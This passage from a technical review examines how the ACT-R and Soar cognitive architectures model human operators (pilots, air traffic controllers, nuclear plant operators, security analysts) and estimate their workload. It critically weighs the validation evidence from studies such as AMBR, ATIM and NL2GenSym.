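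A safer approach is to look for signs of difficulty in the person's own work. *Situated Plan Attribution for Intelligent Tutoring* (Hill and Johnson, 1994) describes REACT, a tutor for people learning to operate deep-space communications stations. REACT focused on interpreting the points where a trainee had trouble completing the task. The paper also calls these points "impasses", but they occurred in the trainee's work rather than in a simulation.

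### Soar and ACT-R compared

Soar and ACT-R have similar structures, but ACT-R's developers mainly want a close fit to human data, while Soar's mainly want capable AI agents.

| | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| One mental step | One rule, about 50 ms | One Soar operator, about 50 ms |
| Rules that fire together | One | Many |
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers with one chunk each | No fixed limit |
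| Forgetting | New information overwrites buffers, and long-term memories lose activation | Working-memory decay is optional and rarely used; activation affects recall of facts |
| No rule settles the next step | No signal that the rules can read | An impasse and a substate |

Laird considers working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between Soar and ACT-R. A simulated controller in Soar could easily keep the altitudes of 20 aircraft in working memory, while one in ACT-R would have to keep retrieving them from long-term memory and might forget one or confuse two. An assistant that needs to predict when a controller will forget a clearance would therefore do better with ACT-R, unless the modeller added similar limits to Soar.

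Soar and ACT-R share the figure of 50 ms, but they differ in how much a modeller can put into one step. The National Research Council points out that a Soar operator can be arbitrarily complex. One modeller might treat "check the altitude and issue the clearance" as a single step, while another might divide it into five, and their models would predict different times. ACT-R gives the modeller less freedom because it limits what one rule can do.

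Soar can still match human data closely in some tasks. One Soar model takes the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage". The best version accounted for 98% of the variation in how difficult people found the problems. The model relied on a long-term memory for facts that uses activation much as ACT-R does. Soar's developers added this memory after the National Research Council's 1998 review, which described Soar as storing all its permanent knowledge as rules.

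Soar also has a separate memory for events, which automatically records the main contents of working memory after each decision. A simulated controller could use it to replay the last few minutes and work out where a plan went wrong. This is harder in ACT-R, which doesn't automatically store the contents of all its buffers together in the order they occurred.

Laird suggests that a future architecture could combine Soar operators, a limited working memory and a buffer that signals impasses. Such a system might represent both a controller who forgets a clearance and one who doesn't know which clearance to give. Laird leaves open whether this system would reason as well as Soar or reflect human limits accurately.

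### The Common Model and metacognition

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom described what ACT-R, Soar and a newer architecture, Sigma, have in common. They called it a standard model of the mind, and researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. The model has a working memory, long-term memories for skills and facts, and modules for perception and movement. These parts interact in a cycle that selects one action at a time.

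The Common Model is a specification rather than a program, so it can't simulate a controller by itself. Modellers also can't use it to move a finished operator model from one architecture to another. Laird reports that no automatic translation between ACT-R and Soar is possible, although some higher-level languages can produce programs for both. Agreement between the architectures is weaker evidence about the mind than it might seem, because their developers borrowed ideas from one another and Rosenbloom helped to build both Soar and Sigma.

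The original Common Model covers routine thinking about a task. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, want it to include reasoning about one's own thinking as well. Some other architectures have special modules that monitor the rest of the mind. The proposal instead uses the ordinary reasoning cycle and adds three kinds of information to it:

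- Each module would report on its own processing, for example that a memory search had failed or that a result was uncertain.
- A memory for events would let the simulated person review earlier reasoning.
- Working memory would hold imagined situations, marked so that the model doesn't confuse them with the real one.

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules don't determine an action. It stores past situations in episodic memory and can represent imagined ones in substates. ACT-R's modules indicate whether a memory search succeeded, but modellers have to use their own conventions to mark situations as imagined.

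In one example from the proposal, a person trying to guess the five-letter word in the game Wordle thinks of "tripe" and notices that the word is uncommon yet feels very familiar. The player concludes that it was probably a previous answer and rejects it, without remembering when it appeared.

Confidence of this kind would be useful in an operator model. In the earlier ACT-R example, a pilot who recalled another aircraft's altitude simply entered it. If the model could also represent doubt, the simulated pilot might ask the controller to repeat the clearance. Rules in standard ACT-R and Soar can't read a memory's activation directly, but Laird has suggested letting them do so, as a rough indication of confidence. The 2025 proposal illustrates its ideas with worked examples and does not test them against human data. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom,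 Laird and colleagues, 2024) describes a related extension with separate modules for emotion and for assessing one's own thinking.

### Soar's record with people at work

The largest Soar models of people at work simulate military pilots. TacAir-Soar, developed from 1992 to 1997, simulates pilots of fixed-wing aircraft and has more than 8,000 rules. A related system, RWA-Soar, simulates helicopter pilots.

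*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing aircraft missions. Its simulated pilots communicated with people and with each other, and accepted new orders in flight. The system flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 training exercise for 48 hours without a break.

This is strong evidence that Soar can handle a large body of job knowledge in real time, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what a particular pilot will do. The developers aimed for believable behaviour, and a simulated pilot can be believable without making the same choice as a real one. The National Research Council also warned that, across the architectures it reviewed, most validation of complete models relied on expert opinion instead of data on human performance. The synthetic pilots it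 described had not yet run with learning switched on.

Researchers have compared some smaller Soar models with human behaviour, including models of driving and a simplified air traffic control task. Another model, NTD-Soar, simulated the NASA test director, who helps prepare a space shuttle for launch. It combined language, vision and knowledge of the job, but ran slower than real time in the 1990s. Speed is less of an obstacle now. Laird reports that Soar can make a decision within about 50 ms even with millions of items in long-term memory.

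No published study appears to have used a Soar model of a live operator to drive an assistant's decisions. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Applying the SOAR Architecture to Model Cognitive Functions in a Kill Chain* proposes a model of naval operators who have too much information to process and too little time to decide. However, the plan is to connect the model to a simulation of naval operations, where it would help evaluate tactical systems and procedures.

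## Turning an operator's job into a running model

A large operator model such as TacAir-Soar needs thousands of rules, which a modeller normally writes by hand after studying the job. The modeller first finds out what operators do, then breaks the work into goals and subgoals, writes down the facts operators rely on and turns their know-how into production rules. The model also needs a simulated interface and parameter values. Finally, the modeller should compare the model's behaviour with data not used to build it.

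### From interviews to rules

The first step, task analysis, breaks a job into what an operator must notice, decide and do. Procedures manuals are a convenient source, but they describe how the work should go. Lenat and colleagues note that ergonomists study what workers really do, and treat departures from the procedure as ways of adapting to circumstances. To capture those departures, a modeller must spend time with the people who do the work. For the welding project, this meant two years in an office among engineers and one week of beginners' welding training.

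Interviews still leave the modeller a lot of freedom. Fan He's University of Waterloo doctoral thesis, *Integrating Cognitive Work Analysis into an ACT-R Model for Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), describes an early attempt to model drivers during a cyberattack on their car. There was no standard way to turn the drivers' comments into rules, so the rules were based on the modeller's own assumptions. The thesis also cites Marewski and Mehlhorn, who built several ACT-R models of one simple task from different theories of how people decide and got significantly different results.

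The thesis addresses this problem with cognitive work analysis, a method that grew out of nuclear plant control and is used to describe complex workplaces. It includes an abstraction hierarchy, which links the purposes of a workplace to the equipment and information that serve them. This gives the modeller a list of facts to store as chunks. A decision ladder charts the stages between noticing a problem and acting on it, including the shortcuts that experienced people take, and helps the modeller work out which rules should follow which. Strategies analysis records the different routes people take from one stage to the next, and each route becomes a set of rules that competes with the others.

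ACT-R's simulated eyes and hands also need a screen with every gauge and button in the right place. In the main experiment of Fan He's thesis, the volunteers' screens ranged from 13 to 27 inches. Fan He estimates that this variation could change the time for one decision by a second or two.

Gauges are also hard to model, because ACT-R's rules and memories work best with distinct categories, while temperatures and pressures change continuously. Lew, Mortenson and colleagues met this problem in *Development of a Dynamic Cognitive Modeling Architecture of Human Reliability Simulation* (2022), when they connected ACT-R's memory equations to Rancor, a simplified simulator of a nuclear power plant. They labelled a water level below 40% "low", 40% to 60% "normal" and anything higher "high", and added a label for whether it was falling, stable or rising. The simulator's developer, who was also the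 modeller, chose the cut-offs. Because the model labels 57% "normal", it can't represent an operator who starts to worry at that level.

### A checklist in five rules

A steam generator uses heat from the reactor to boil water, and operators have to keep its water level within limits. With Lew and colleagues' categories, a modeller could write a simple level check as five rules:

1. If the goal is to start the check, look at the level gauge and change the goal to reading the level.
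2. If the goal is to read the level and a reading has arrived, store it in the problem state, look at the trend arrow and change the goal to reading the trend.
3. If the goal is to read the trend and it has arrived, add it to the problem state, ask memory for the right response and change the goal to choosing a response.
4. If the goal is to choose a response and memory has supplied one, press the matching button and change the goal to "finished".
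5. If the goal is to choose a response and memory has supplied nothing, look at the written procedure and change the goal to following it.

Declarative memory holds facts such as "level high and rising: close the valve a little". If the level is high and rising, the two buffers change like this:

| Moment | Goal buffer | Problem-state buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Start the check | Empty |
| After rule 1 | Read the level | Empty |
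| After rule 2 | Read the trend | Level high |
| After rule 3 | Choose a response | Level high and rising |
| After rule 4 | Finished | Level high and rising |
| After rule 5, if memory fails | Follow the written procedure | Level high and rising |

The model now predicts how long the task takes. Four rule firings take 0.2 seconds, and encoding the level takes 0.085. Storing the level in the problem state takes another 0.2 seconds, during which the eyes can read the trend. Recall adds 0.21 seconds if it takes as long as it did for the pilot's clearance, and the keypress adds 0.2 if a finger is already on the button. With these assumptions, the simulated operator finishes in about 0.9 seconds.

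The model also predicts when an interruption would do harm. If a colleague asks for a calculation just after rule 2, the calculation displaces "level high" from the problem state, and the simulated operator must recover the reading from memory or look again. An interruption before rule 1 would only delay the task.

A fuller model would include the other combinations that Lew and colleagues list. For instance, the operator should close the valve a little when the level is normal but rising, which prevents the alarm from sounding. Lew and colleagues suggest that the timing of the response is a rough sign of situation awareness, because an operator who is following the trend acts before the alarm and one who isn't acts after it.

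Lew and colleagues trained the simulated memory on examples rather than writing these responses as rules, but training became impractical as the number of alarms grew. With five responses, five relevant alarms and five irrelevant ones, the model needed about a million repetitions per alarm to respond accurately. They therefore split the job between two memory models, one to recognise the state of the plant and a smaller one to manage the steam generators.

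### Why diagnosis is harder to model

The level check is easy to model because the procedure specifies what to look at, in what order, and what each reading means. But if the level keeps rising after the operator closes the valve, the valve may be stuck, the gauge may be wrong, or water may be leaking in from somewhere else. The operator has to decide what to check first, and what they find affects what to check next. Even six independent checks can be done in 720 orders.

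A modeller can write rules for the causes that experts mention in interviews, but if the real operator thinks of another cause, the model has no rule for it. Learning doesn't solve this in ACT-R because, as Fan He points out, rewards only change the model's preferences among its existing rules. Soar can search for a solution when it reaches an impasse, but only with the Soar operators that the modeller supplied.

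When there are only a few ways to do a job, the modeller can build each of them, as researchers did with two strategies for supervising drones. Improvised work can be done in too many ways to build them all. *A Multi-Scale Cognitive Interaction Model of Instrument Operations* (Segal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) models the control room of an X-ray laser at Stanford where almost every experiment is different. The team has a few days of beam time and must keep deciding whether to use a scarce sample now or wait until the instrument is working better. Segal and colleagues contrast this work with the "stable regularity" of aviation and power plants, and they aim only for rough predictions of how a new interface or workflow would affect efficiency. Such predictions may be enough to choose between two designs, but an assistant that has to judge whether one person's next decision is a mistake needs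 much more precision.

### A test with security analysts

Alert triage combines routine work and diagnosis, so it shows where this kind of model stops working. In a security operations centre, junior analysts review warnings about possible cyberattacks. They log harmless alerts, block clear threats and escalate difficult cases to a senior colleague. A document called a runbook lists the patterns that call for each response.

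Fan He built an imitation of the analysts' software with 17 alerts. Ten matched patterns in the runbook, and seven were ambiguous. Twelve people, most of them with some cybersecurity background, worked through the alerts and explained their decisions. Their explanations revealed three strategies. Some people followed the runbook, and some took a shortcut, looking mainly at the severity rating and one or two other prominent items. Experts often took an adaptive approach, seeking information the runbook did not mention. One considered how busy the senior analysts were before sending them another alert.

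The thesis compares two ACT-R models. The basic model checks every feature of an alert in a fixed sequence, while the model informed by cognitive work analysis can also take the shortcut. A shortcut decision can take as few as 17 rules, while the runbook strategy takes more than 30. The test data came from 25 other people, mostly novices whom Fan He recruited online.

| | Basic model | Model with shortcuts |
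|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's average time per alert | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Typical error in time (root mean square) | 1.39 s | 1.30 s |
| Statistical test for a difference from people's decisions | p = 0.18 | p = 0.08 |

The improvement in timing is encouraging but uncertain, because with only ten alerts, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. The model with shortcuts was no better at predicting what people decided, and it escalated alerts that people tended to log. Neither model's decisions differed significantly from people's, but in such a small test that is weak evidence of a match.

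Fan He raised the time per rule firing from ACT-R's usual 50 ms to 250 ms to allow for a complex task and inexperienced users. Thirty firings then take 7.5 seconds instead of 1.5. People took 15.8 seconds per alert on average, so a parameter that modellers usually leave at its default can account for almost half of that time.

Neither model includes the adaptive strategy. Fan He excluded it, along with all seven ambiguous alerts, because people's reasoning varied from case to case and drew on information that wasn't on the screen. The comparison also leaves out trials in which people opened an alert's details page, which reduced the data from 250 trials to 161. Changes of mind are missing too, although 13 of the 21 people with complete records later revised some of their decisions, sometimes because they noticed they had escalated too many alerts. An analyst would probably want most help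 with the ambiguous alerts, which neither model covers.

### Predicting times from the screen layout

Writing rules for every screen in a control room would take a long time. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *ATIM* by calculating how long an operator will take directly from measurements of the interface. NuHF-Claw, another system for nuclear control rooms, includes a related operator model.

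ATIM needs three measurements for each step of a procedure. N is the number of items on the screen, S is the share of item pairs with confusingly similar names, and D is the distance in pixels that the mouse has to travel. The predicted time in seconds is

T = V × N × (1 + S) + a + b × log₂(D/50 + 1) + C × S + I × N × S

The first term represents visual search, which takes longer on a crowded screen. The terms with a and b represent the mouse movement and follow Fitts' law. C × S is the time needed to tell similar labels apart, and the last term adds time for screens that are both crowded and confusing. Xiao and colleagues fitted V, a, b, C and I to data.

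The software then writes a short fragment of ACT-R code for each step, with the calculated time built in. A modeller could later assemble these fragments into a complete model. The published predictions come from the equation, so they test its account of searching and pointing, not ACT-R's account of memory or choice.

Students and experienced operators followed printed procedures and checked values on a screen in a simulated control room. After removing outliers, Xiao and colleagues had 381 student trials and 167 operator trials. They used a clustering program to sort the steps into easy, moderate and hard, then fitted the five numbers separately for each group and difficulty level, giving 30 fitted numbers in all.

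For the main test, Xiao and colleagues fitted the equation to 70% of the trials and predicted the other 30%. Its predictions of each step's average time were off by 3.17 seconds on average and correlated with the real times at 0.664. They also report a smaller error for operators (2.30 seconds) than for students (3.09 seconds). However, the overall error they list beside those figures is for the full data set, so this comparison probably includes trials used for fitting.

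The study does not compare ATIM with any other model, not even one that predicts the average time for every step, so it is impossible to tell how much the theory contributes. An error of three seconds hardly matters to an engineer checking whether operators can finish a procedure in ten minutes, but it matters more to an assistant judging whether an operator is unusually slow to press one button. In the full data, ATIM's predictions were off by more than five seconds for 14 of the 69 step averages.

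The fitted numbers also give reason to doubt ATIM's explanations. Moderate steps have the most confusing labels, yet for a student on a moderate step with average measurements, the equation gives 0.57 seconds for visual search, 4.90 for moving the mouse and only 0.02 for telling the labels apart. The mouse time probably includes a good deal of thinking. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the equation assigns time to movement although the real difficulty is cognitive, perhaps because people search and check repeatedly. A designer who took the breakdown literally would move the buttons closer together instead of making the labels clearer.

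### Language models as modellers

Language models could do much of the work of writing facts and rules. *Generating Chunks for Cognitive Architectures* (2024) proposes extracting things, their attributes and their relationships from ordinary text and storing them as chunks. In *NL2CA* (2025), a language model translates people's descriptions of how they make decisions into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "wait until the lane is clear". An automatic critic refines the logic, and the system converts it into production rules. The paper examines the method in simulated driving.

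*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed test with Soar. The puzzles involve measuring out an exact amount of water with unmarked jugs, such as one litre with a three-litre and a five-litre jug. A language model reads the puzzle, looks up relevant parts of Soar's documentation and some example rules, and writes a set of rules, which Soar runs. A second language model then reads the record of the run, including any impasses, and suggests repairs. The cycle repeats, and the best rules so far become examples for the next attempt.

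Running the rules reveals errors that are hard to spot by reading them, such as an endless loop of filling and emptying the same jug. The system produced working rules for 86% of 100 puzzles with a Gemini model and 91% with a Qwen model. Given one example and no chance to revise, the same Qwen model managed 66% and a larger Gemini model 55%. With no example, neither model succeeded on any puzzle. The Gemini models date from March and April 2025, and newer models write code much better, so these rates are probably out of date.

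The test for the rules is a more lasting problem for anyone modelling a person. Yuan and colleagues count a set of rules as successful if it solves the puzzle, and they reward it for using fewer steps. In one case the generated rules avoided every arrangement of water that had already occurred. This is a sensible way to solve the puzzle, but a person would struggle to remember all those arrangements and would sometimes repeat them. The repair cycle would remove such mistakes, which an operator model is supposed to predict.

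The same cycle could instead reward rules for matching people's choices, delays and errors. That would require detailed records of people doing the job. It would also worsen the old problem of fitting, since a language model can try far more sets of rules than a human modeller.

### Whether a good fit is good evidence

Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that psychologists are wrong to trust a theory just because it fits the data closely after they adjust its parameters. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how much the data vary, and whether other plausible results would have contradicted it. Roberts and Pashler know of no theory supported mainly by close fits that later led to clear progress. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, add that human data are noisy, so the model with the closest fit is not necessarily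 nearest to the truth. A flexible model can fit the noise in one experiment and then do worse on the next.

Defenders of cognitive architectures reply that much of an ACT-R model isn't free to vary. Its timing and its limit of one rule at a time come from earlier work and apply to every task. These constraints can produce predictions that could easily have failed, such as the 50 ms limit on delays when people combine two well-practised tasks.

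That reply is stronger for laboratory tasks than for operator models. The time per rule is supposed to be fixed, but the triage model changed it by a factor of five. Fan He also notes that splitting the rules into smaller steps would have slowed the model in a similar way, so the model's speed would still have been adjustable with that parameter fixed. Published fits for fatigue have a related weakness. According to Lew and colleagues, modellers often adjust parameters by trial and error until the model performs about as badly as tired people do, and then assume that fatigue affects those parameters.

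Tests on new data are a better safeguard, but how much they show depends on what is new. Robinson, Adelman and Yu, in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, distinguish fitting one set of parameters to several conditions from estimating the parameters in one condition and using them to predict another. An assistant always has to do the second. ATIM predicted new trials in the same control room, and the triage model predicted new people handling the same alerts on the same interface. In a harder test, the modeller would fix the rules and parameters in advance, then predict how new operators behave in a scenario the modeller has never seen. The model would also need to predict better than a simple baseline, such as the average time other operators took on similar steps.

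## Estimating workload from the model

A running operator model shows which parts of the simulated mind are busy at each moment, but neither ACT-R nor Soar converts this activity into a workload figure. The modeller has to add an assumption about how the activity relates to the effort a person feels. In the steam generator check, for instance, storing a reading takes as long as pressing a button, but the theory doesn't specify which is more demanding.

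Researchers usually test such an assumption against the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they performed, how hard they tried and how frustrated they felt. Estimates from operator models often follow the average ratings of a group. There is much less evidence that they follow one person's ratings, which is what an assistant would need.

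### The AMBR comparison

In a US Air Force project called Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR), several teams modeled people doing the same job so that researchers could compare architectures directly. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) lists the four architectures in the first round: ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar. EPIC-Soar combines Soar's reasoning with EPIC's simulated eyes and hands.

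The job was a simplified form of air traffic control. Each controller looked after a square of airspace with a computer-controlled neighbour on every side. Aircraft flew only north, south, east or west and couldn't collide. The controller accepted and welcomed arriving aircraft, transferred departing ones to a neighbour, told their pilots to contact that neighbour, and answered requests to speed up. Each message took three or four mouse clicks. If the controller accepted or transferred an aircraft too late, it turned red and stopped at the border, and the controller received 50 penalty points plus another 10 for every minute it waited.

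Controllers using the text display had to read three message windows and watch the radar to find out what needed doing. On the colour display, an aircraft changed colour when it needed attention, and the colour indicated which action to take. Every scenario required the same number of actions, but controllers had 10, 7.5 or 5 minutes to complete them.

Rosbe, Chong and Kieras (2001), in *Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints*, report average penalties for people and for EPIC-Soar:

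| Display and speed | People | EPIC-Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, slow | 1.25 | 0 |
| Colour, medium | 5 | 0 |
| Colour, fast | 4.25 | 0 |
| Text, slow | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| Text, medium | 107 | 129 |
| Text, fast | 319 | 497 |

The model reproduced the large effect of the display and the effect of speed in the text conditions, but it did worse than people in all three of those conditions. Rosbe and colleagues suspected that its memory decayed too quickly. They had added ACT-R's base-level activation to Soar's working memory for this task because Soar would otherwise have had a perfect memory of every aircraft. The program also ran much slower than real time, and the developers completed only two to nine runs per condition, too few to say much about how its results varied.

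The ACT-R model in Lebiere's *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications* is simpler and faster. It has 36 rules and runs up to five times faster than real time. Lebiere estimated only two parameters from the task, one second for a mouse action and half a second for a glance, and took the rest from earlier models.

Every run used the same rules and parameters, yet the scores varied widely. A slight delay could make the simulated controller miss a deadline, and dealing with the red aircraft could then make it miss the next one. At medium speed with text, the model's penalties covered almost the same range as people's, apart from two outliers. At high speed, the model's penalties were slightly too high.

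Gluck and Young report that all four architectures approximated the trends and averages in the human data. How well they predicted new data is less clear. The organisers prepared a second set of scenarios and, by Lebiere's account, withheld the human results until the models had run. But Lebiere does not say which set the published ACT-R results come from, and the EPIC-Soar penalties come from scenarios that the modellers had used for tuning. In *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*, Gluck, Pew and Young mention withheld data only for the project's later category-learning experiment.

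### Two ways to score the same job

The AMBR controllers completed the NASA-TLX after each scenario, so each team also needed a workload formula. Lebiere used the share of time that the model spent on demanding tasks:

workload = scaling factor × (time in critical tasks / total time)

The critical tasks are composing a message and searching a text window because something new has just appeared in it. Routine scanning doesn't count. If the model composes a message during an urgent search, the composing time counts twice to reflect the extra workload of multitasking.

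Suppose accepting an aircraft takes four mouse actions of one second each, and with the text display the model first spends two seconds on an urgent search. With the colour display, each aircraft adds four seconds of critical time. With the text display, each adds ten seconds, six for the whole search including the clicks and four for the clicks counted again. If five aircraft arrive in a minute, the ratio is 20/60 = 0.33 with colour and 50/60 = 0.83 with text. If the same five arrive in half a minute, the ratios double to 0.67 and 1.67.

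The gap between the displays has grown from 0.5 to 1, and the slow text scenario still scores higher than the fast colour one. Speed also raised people's ratings more with text than with colour, and even the slowest text scenarios received higher ratings than the fastest colour ones.

EPIC-Soar's formula starts from the amount of work the simulated controller notices:

workload = scaling factor × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / total time

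Each v is the weight of one noticed task, from 1 for welcoming an aircraft to 10 for dealing with a red one. If the simulated controller forgets a task and notices it again, its weight counts again. This happens more often with the text display, so it gets a higher workload score. Rosbe and colleagues call the weights "a fabrication" that roughly follows each task's urgency.

In Lebiere's formula workload comes from being busy, and in EPIC-Soar's it comes from realising that there is something to do. Both give the text display a higher score, so that result can't show which account is right. Their scores would differ for a controller who notices six waiting aircraft and freezes. EPIC-Soar's would be high, while Lebiere's would be low because the controller isn't doing anything.

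### Weighting the modules

Lebiere's measure depends on someone deciding which whole tasks are demanding. A method called cognitive metrics profiling works at a finer level, by adding up the activity of the architecture's modules. In its general form, the average workload over a period T is

W = (w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + wₙTₙ) / T

Each numbered T is the time one module was active, and each w is that module's weight. Jo, Myung and Yoon (2012), in *Quantitative prediction of mental workload with the ACT-R cognitive architecture*, tested a measure based on module activity. Its predictions correlated highly with average NASA-TLX ratings for memorising, choosing from menus, and tasks that combined looking with hand movements. Park and Myung (2013), in *Predicting task-related properties of mental workload with ACT-R cognitive architecture*, extended the approach to predict mental, physical and time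 demands separately, and these predictions also correlated highly with average ratings.

To see how much depends on the weights, imagine a control room with two possible displays. One shows recent readings, so in ten seconds the simulated operator's vision module is active for 4 seconds, memory for 2 and hands for 2. The other hides them, so vision is active for 2 seconds, memory for 4 and hands for 2. With invented weights, the scores are:

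| Weights for vision, memory and hands | Readings shown | Readings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Which display looks more demanding depends on the weights, even though the simulated behaviour is the same in every row. A modeller can choose weights that fit people's ratings, but would then need a different task to test them.

*A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* (Stevens, Fisher and Frame, 2023) applied cognitive metrics profiling to a task based on the work of intelligence analysts. Participants saw a coloured letter, such as a black Q, and looked for it among other letters. They then listened for the words "black Q" on several noisy radio channels, and made a decision based on whether the two searches agreed and how reliable the information was. Eight people spent half an hour on an easy version and half an hour on a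 hard version with more complex sights and sounds.

The hard version slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. The ACT-R model's workload score was 1.06 for the hard version, about 22% higher than the 0.87 for the easy version. The participants' NASA-TLX ratings did not differ reliably. Stevens and colleagues write that people tended very slightly to rate the hard version as more demanding, but the averages they print are lower for the hard version (59.0) than for the easy one (60.1). Either way, a gap of about one point is tiny beside standard deviations of 12.3 and 16.1.

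With eight people, it is impossible to tell whether the workload score was wrong or the study was too small to confirm it. Stevens and colleagues suggest that if more data still show no difference, they may need to revise how much each module contributes to the score. The score also treats waiting for the first letter as effortless, although staying alert for a signal can be tiring.

The model's workload profile over time may be more useful to an assistant than the average. Simulated workload peaked during the visual search and the final decision, while the hard audio search added the longest stretch of work. Making the audio easier would therefore reduce the total most, while helping with the visual search or the decision would lower the peaks. Stevens and colleagues want software to use such profiles when it reassigns tasks within a team. But the experiment collected only one overall rating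 per version, so it couldn't test whether people felt the peaks when the model predicted them.

### Why some pairs of tasks interfere

A weighted sum treats two seconds of memory use the same whether or not another task is waiting for memory. Threaded cognition, the extension of ACT-R that lets several tasks run at once, models the waiting. Each task takes a module as soon as the module is free and releases it as soon as it finishes. If two tasks both have a rule ready to fire, the one that has waited longest goes first, and no separate supervisor decides which task is more urgent.

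Under this scheme, tasks that compete only for the central production system barely delay each other, but tasks that both need the problem state can interfere badly, as in the earlier experiment with subtraction and typing. In *Multitasking While Driving*, Held, Rieger and Borst (2022) tested whether conflict over the problem state also explains how remembering things affects driving.

Salvucci's driver model steers by looking at two points in the middle of the lane. One adaptation places the near point 10 metres ahead and the far point 100 metres ahead. The model uses both to set a new steering angle, then looks again, so anything that delays the next look also delays the next correction. Marshall and Bartels (2005), in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload*, report that Salvucci's model closely matched how real drivers divided their gaze between the road and a radio or phone.

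The original model did not account for lane width, so Held and colleagues added a more relaxed way of driving. The simulated driver holds the wheel steady until the car nears the edge of the lane, then steers actively for a while to bring it back. In a narrow lane the car reaches the edge sooner, so the driver must steer actively more often.

In the experiment, people drove in a simulator on an open motorway with 3.5-metre lanes or through roadworks with 2.5-metre lanes. They passed a new speed limit sign every 20 seconds. In the easiest version they had to drive at the speed shown on the latest sign, and in the hardest at the speed shown four signs earlier. The analysis covered 22 drivers.

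The simulated driver remembers the signs as a linked list and finds the right one by working backwards from the latest, placing each sign in the problem state in turn. Going back four signs takes at least four swaps of 200 ms each, which keeps the problem state busy for at least 0.8 seconds. Held and colleagues compared two versions of the model. In the central-bottleneck version, remembering delays steering only when both tasks have a rule ready at the same moment. In the problem-state version, the driver also can't begin a new steering correction while the problem state is busy.

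Real drivers made fewer steering corrections as they had more signs to remember. The problem-state version reproduced this decline and the central-bottleneck version didn't. The results for lane position were less clear:

| Measure | Central bottleneck | Problem state |
|---|---|---|
| Steering corrections: typical error | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Steering corrections: R² | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Distance from lane centre: typical error | 0.22 | 0.15 |
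| Distance from lane centre: R² | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Mistakes about speed: typical error | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mistakes about speed: R² | 0.95 | 0.83 |

R² measures how closely the pattern of a model's predictions follows the human data, while root-mean-square error measures how far off the values typically are. For lane position, the problem-state version came closer to the real distances but got the pattern wrong, because it drifted further from the centre of the narrow lane as memory load increased and real drivers didn't. Drivers generally kept to their lane about as well under high memory load as under low, so fewer corrections did not necessarily mean worse driving, although they may have drifted more in the wide lane at the highest load.

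Held and colleagues conclude that the conflict lies in working memory. The steering results favour that explanation, but the researchers added the link between steering and the problem state by hand and fitted each version's steering settings to the drivers' behaviour. The next test would be to keep those settings unchanged and predict the effect of a different memory task. If the explanation holds, an assistant could help more by displaying the old speed limits than by taking over the steering.

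### Pupils, brain signals and waiting requests

An assistant could also estimate workload from the operator's body or the system's records, without a cognitive model. Marshall and Bartels compared these approaches by repeating the AMBR task with 16 experienced video game players. They used their employer's patented index to measure the abrupt bursts of pupil dilation that accompany mental effort. They also ran Lebiere's ACT-R model, changing it only to follow each person's actual clicks, and counted the requests waiting for a response.

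The workload comparison used only the text display. All the measures rose with time pressure:

| Time pressure | NASA-TLX | ACT-R workload | Pupil index | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.67 | 0.512 | 0.391 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 3.80 | 0.546 | 0.393 | 1.26 |
| High | 4.88 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 1.79 |

The results were less favorable when Marshall and Bartels compared individuals. If the model could identify who found the task hardest, its workload scores should have been highest for the people who gave the highest ratings. Instead, scores and ratings had correlations of −0.13, −0.34 and −0.39 at the three levels of time pressure. The pupil index did no better, at −0.10, −0.28 and −0.34. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and with 16 people a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.5 to be significant. The study therefore can't rule out a modest relationship,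 but it doesn't support using either measure to rank individual operators.

The model had little chance of capturing individual differences because it gave everyone the same memory and speed of thought. Its scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.64 across all 48 text scenarios, while people's ratings ranged from 0.50 to 7.75. As a possible remedy, Lebiere suggests measuring how much attention a person has available for spreading activation on one task, then using that value to predict their performance on others.

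The count of waiting requests tracked people's workload ratings surprisingly well. Consistent differences between people accounted for 35% of the variation in ratings, and adding the count raised this to 88%. Adding the ACT-R measures as well raised it to 89%, which was not a significant improvement, while adding the pupil measures instead raised it significantly, to 92%. The count did well partly because time pressure increased both the backlog and the ratings. At a single level of time pressure, the correlation between the count and the ratings was between 0.38 and 0.47. Still, an assistant connected to the controller's screen could count waiting requests without a cognitive model.

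*Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings*, a 2007 report from the US Federal Aviation Administration, also found simple counts effective. It compared formulas based on what an observer could see, such as the number of aircraft and messages, with formulas based on simulated busy time and the use of mental resources. The formulas that explained the most variation in workload ratings included the number of activities, weighted by priority. EPIC-Soar's formula similarly adds up noticed tasks and gives urgent ones more weight.

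A count of waiting requests gives two controllers with three requests each the same score, even if one has not seen them and the other is struggling to remember what to do. An operator model can represent that difference. It can also estimate the workload of a display that nobody has built yet, when there are no requests to count or pupil sizes to measure.

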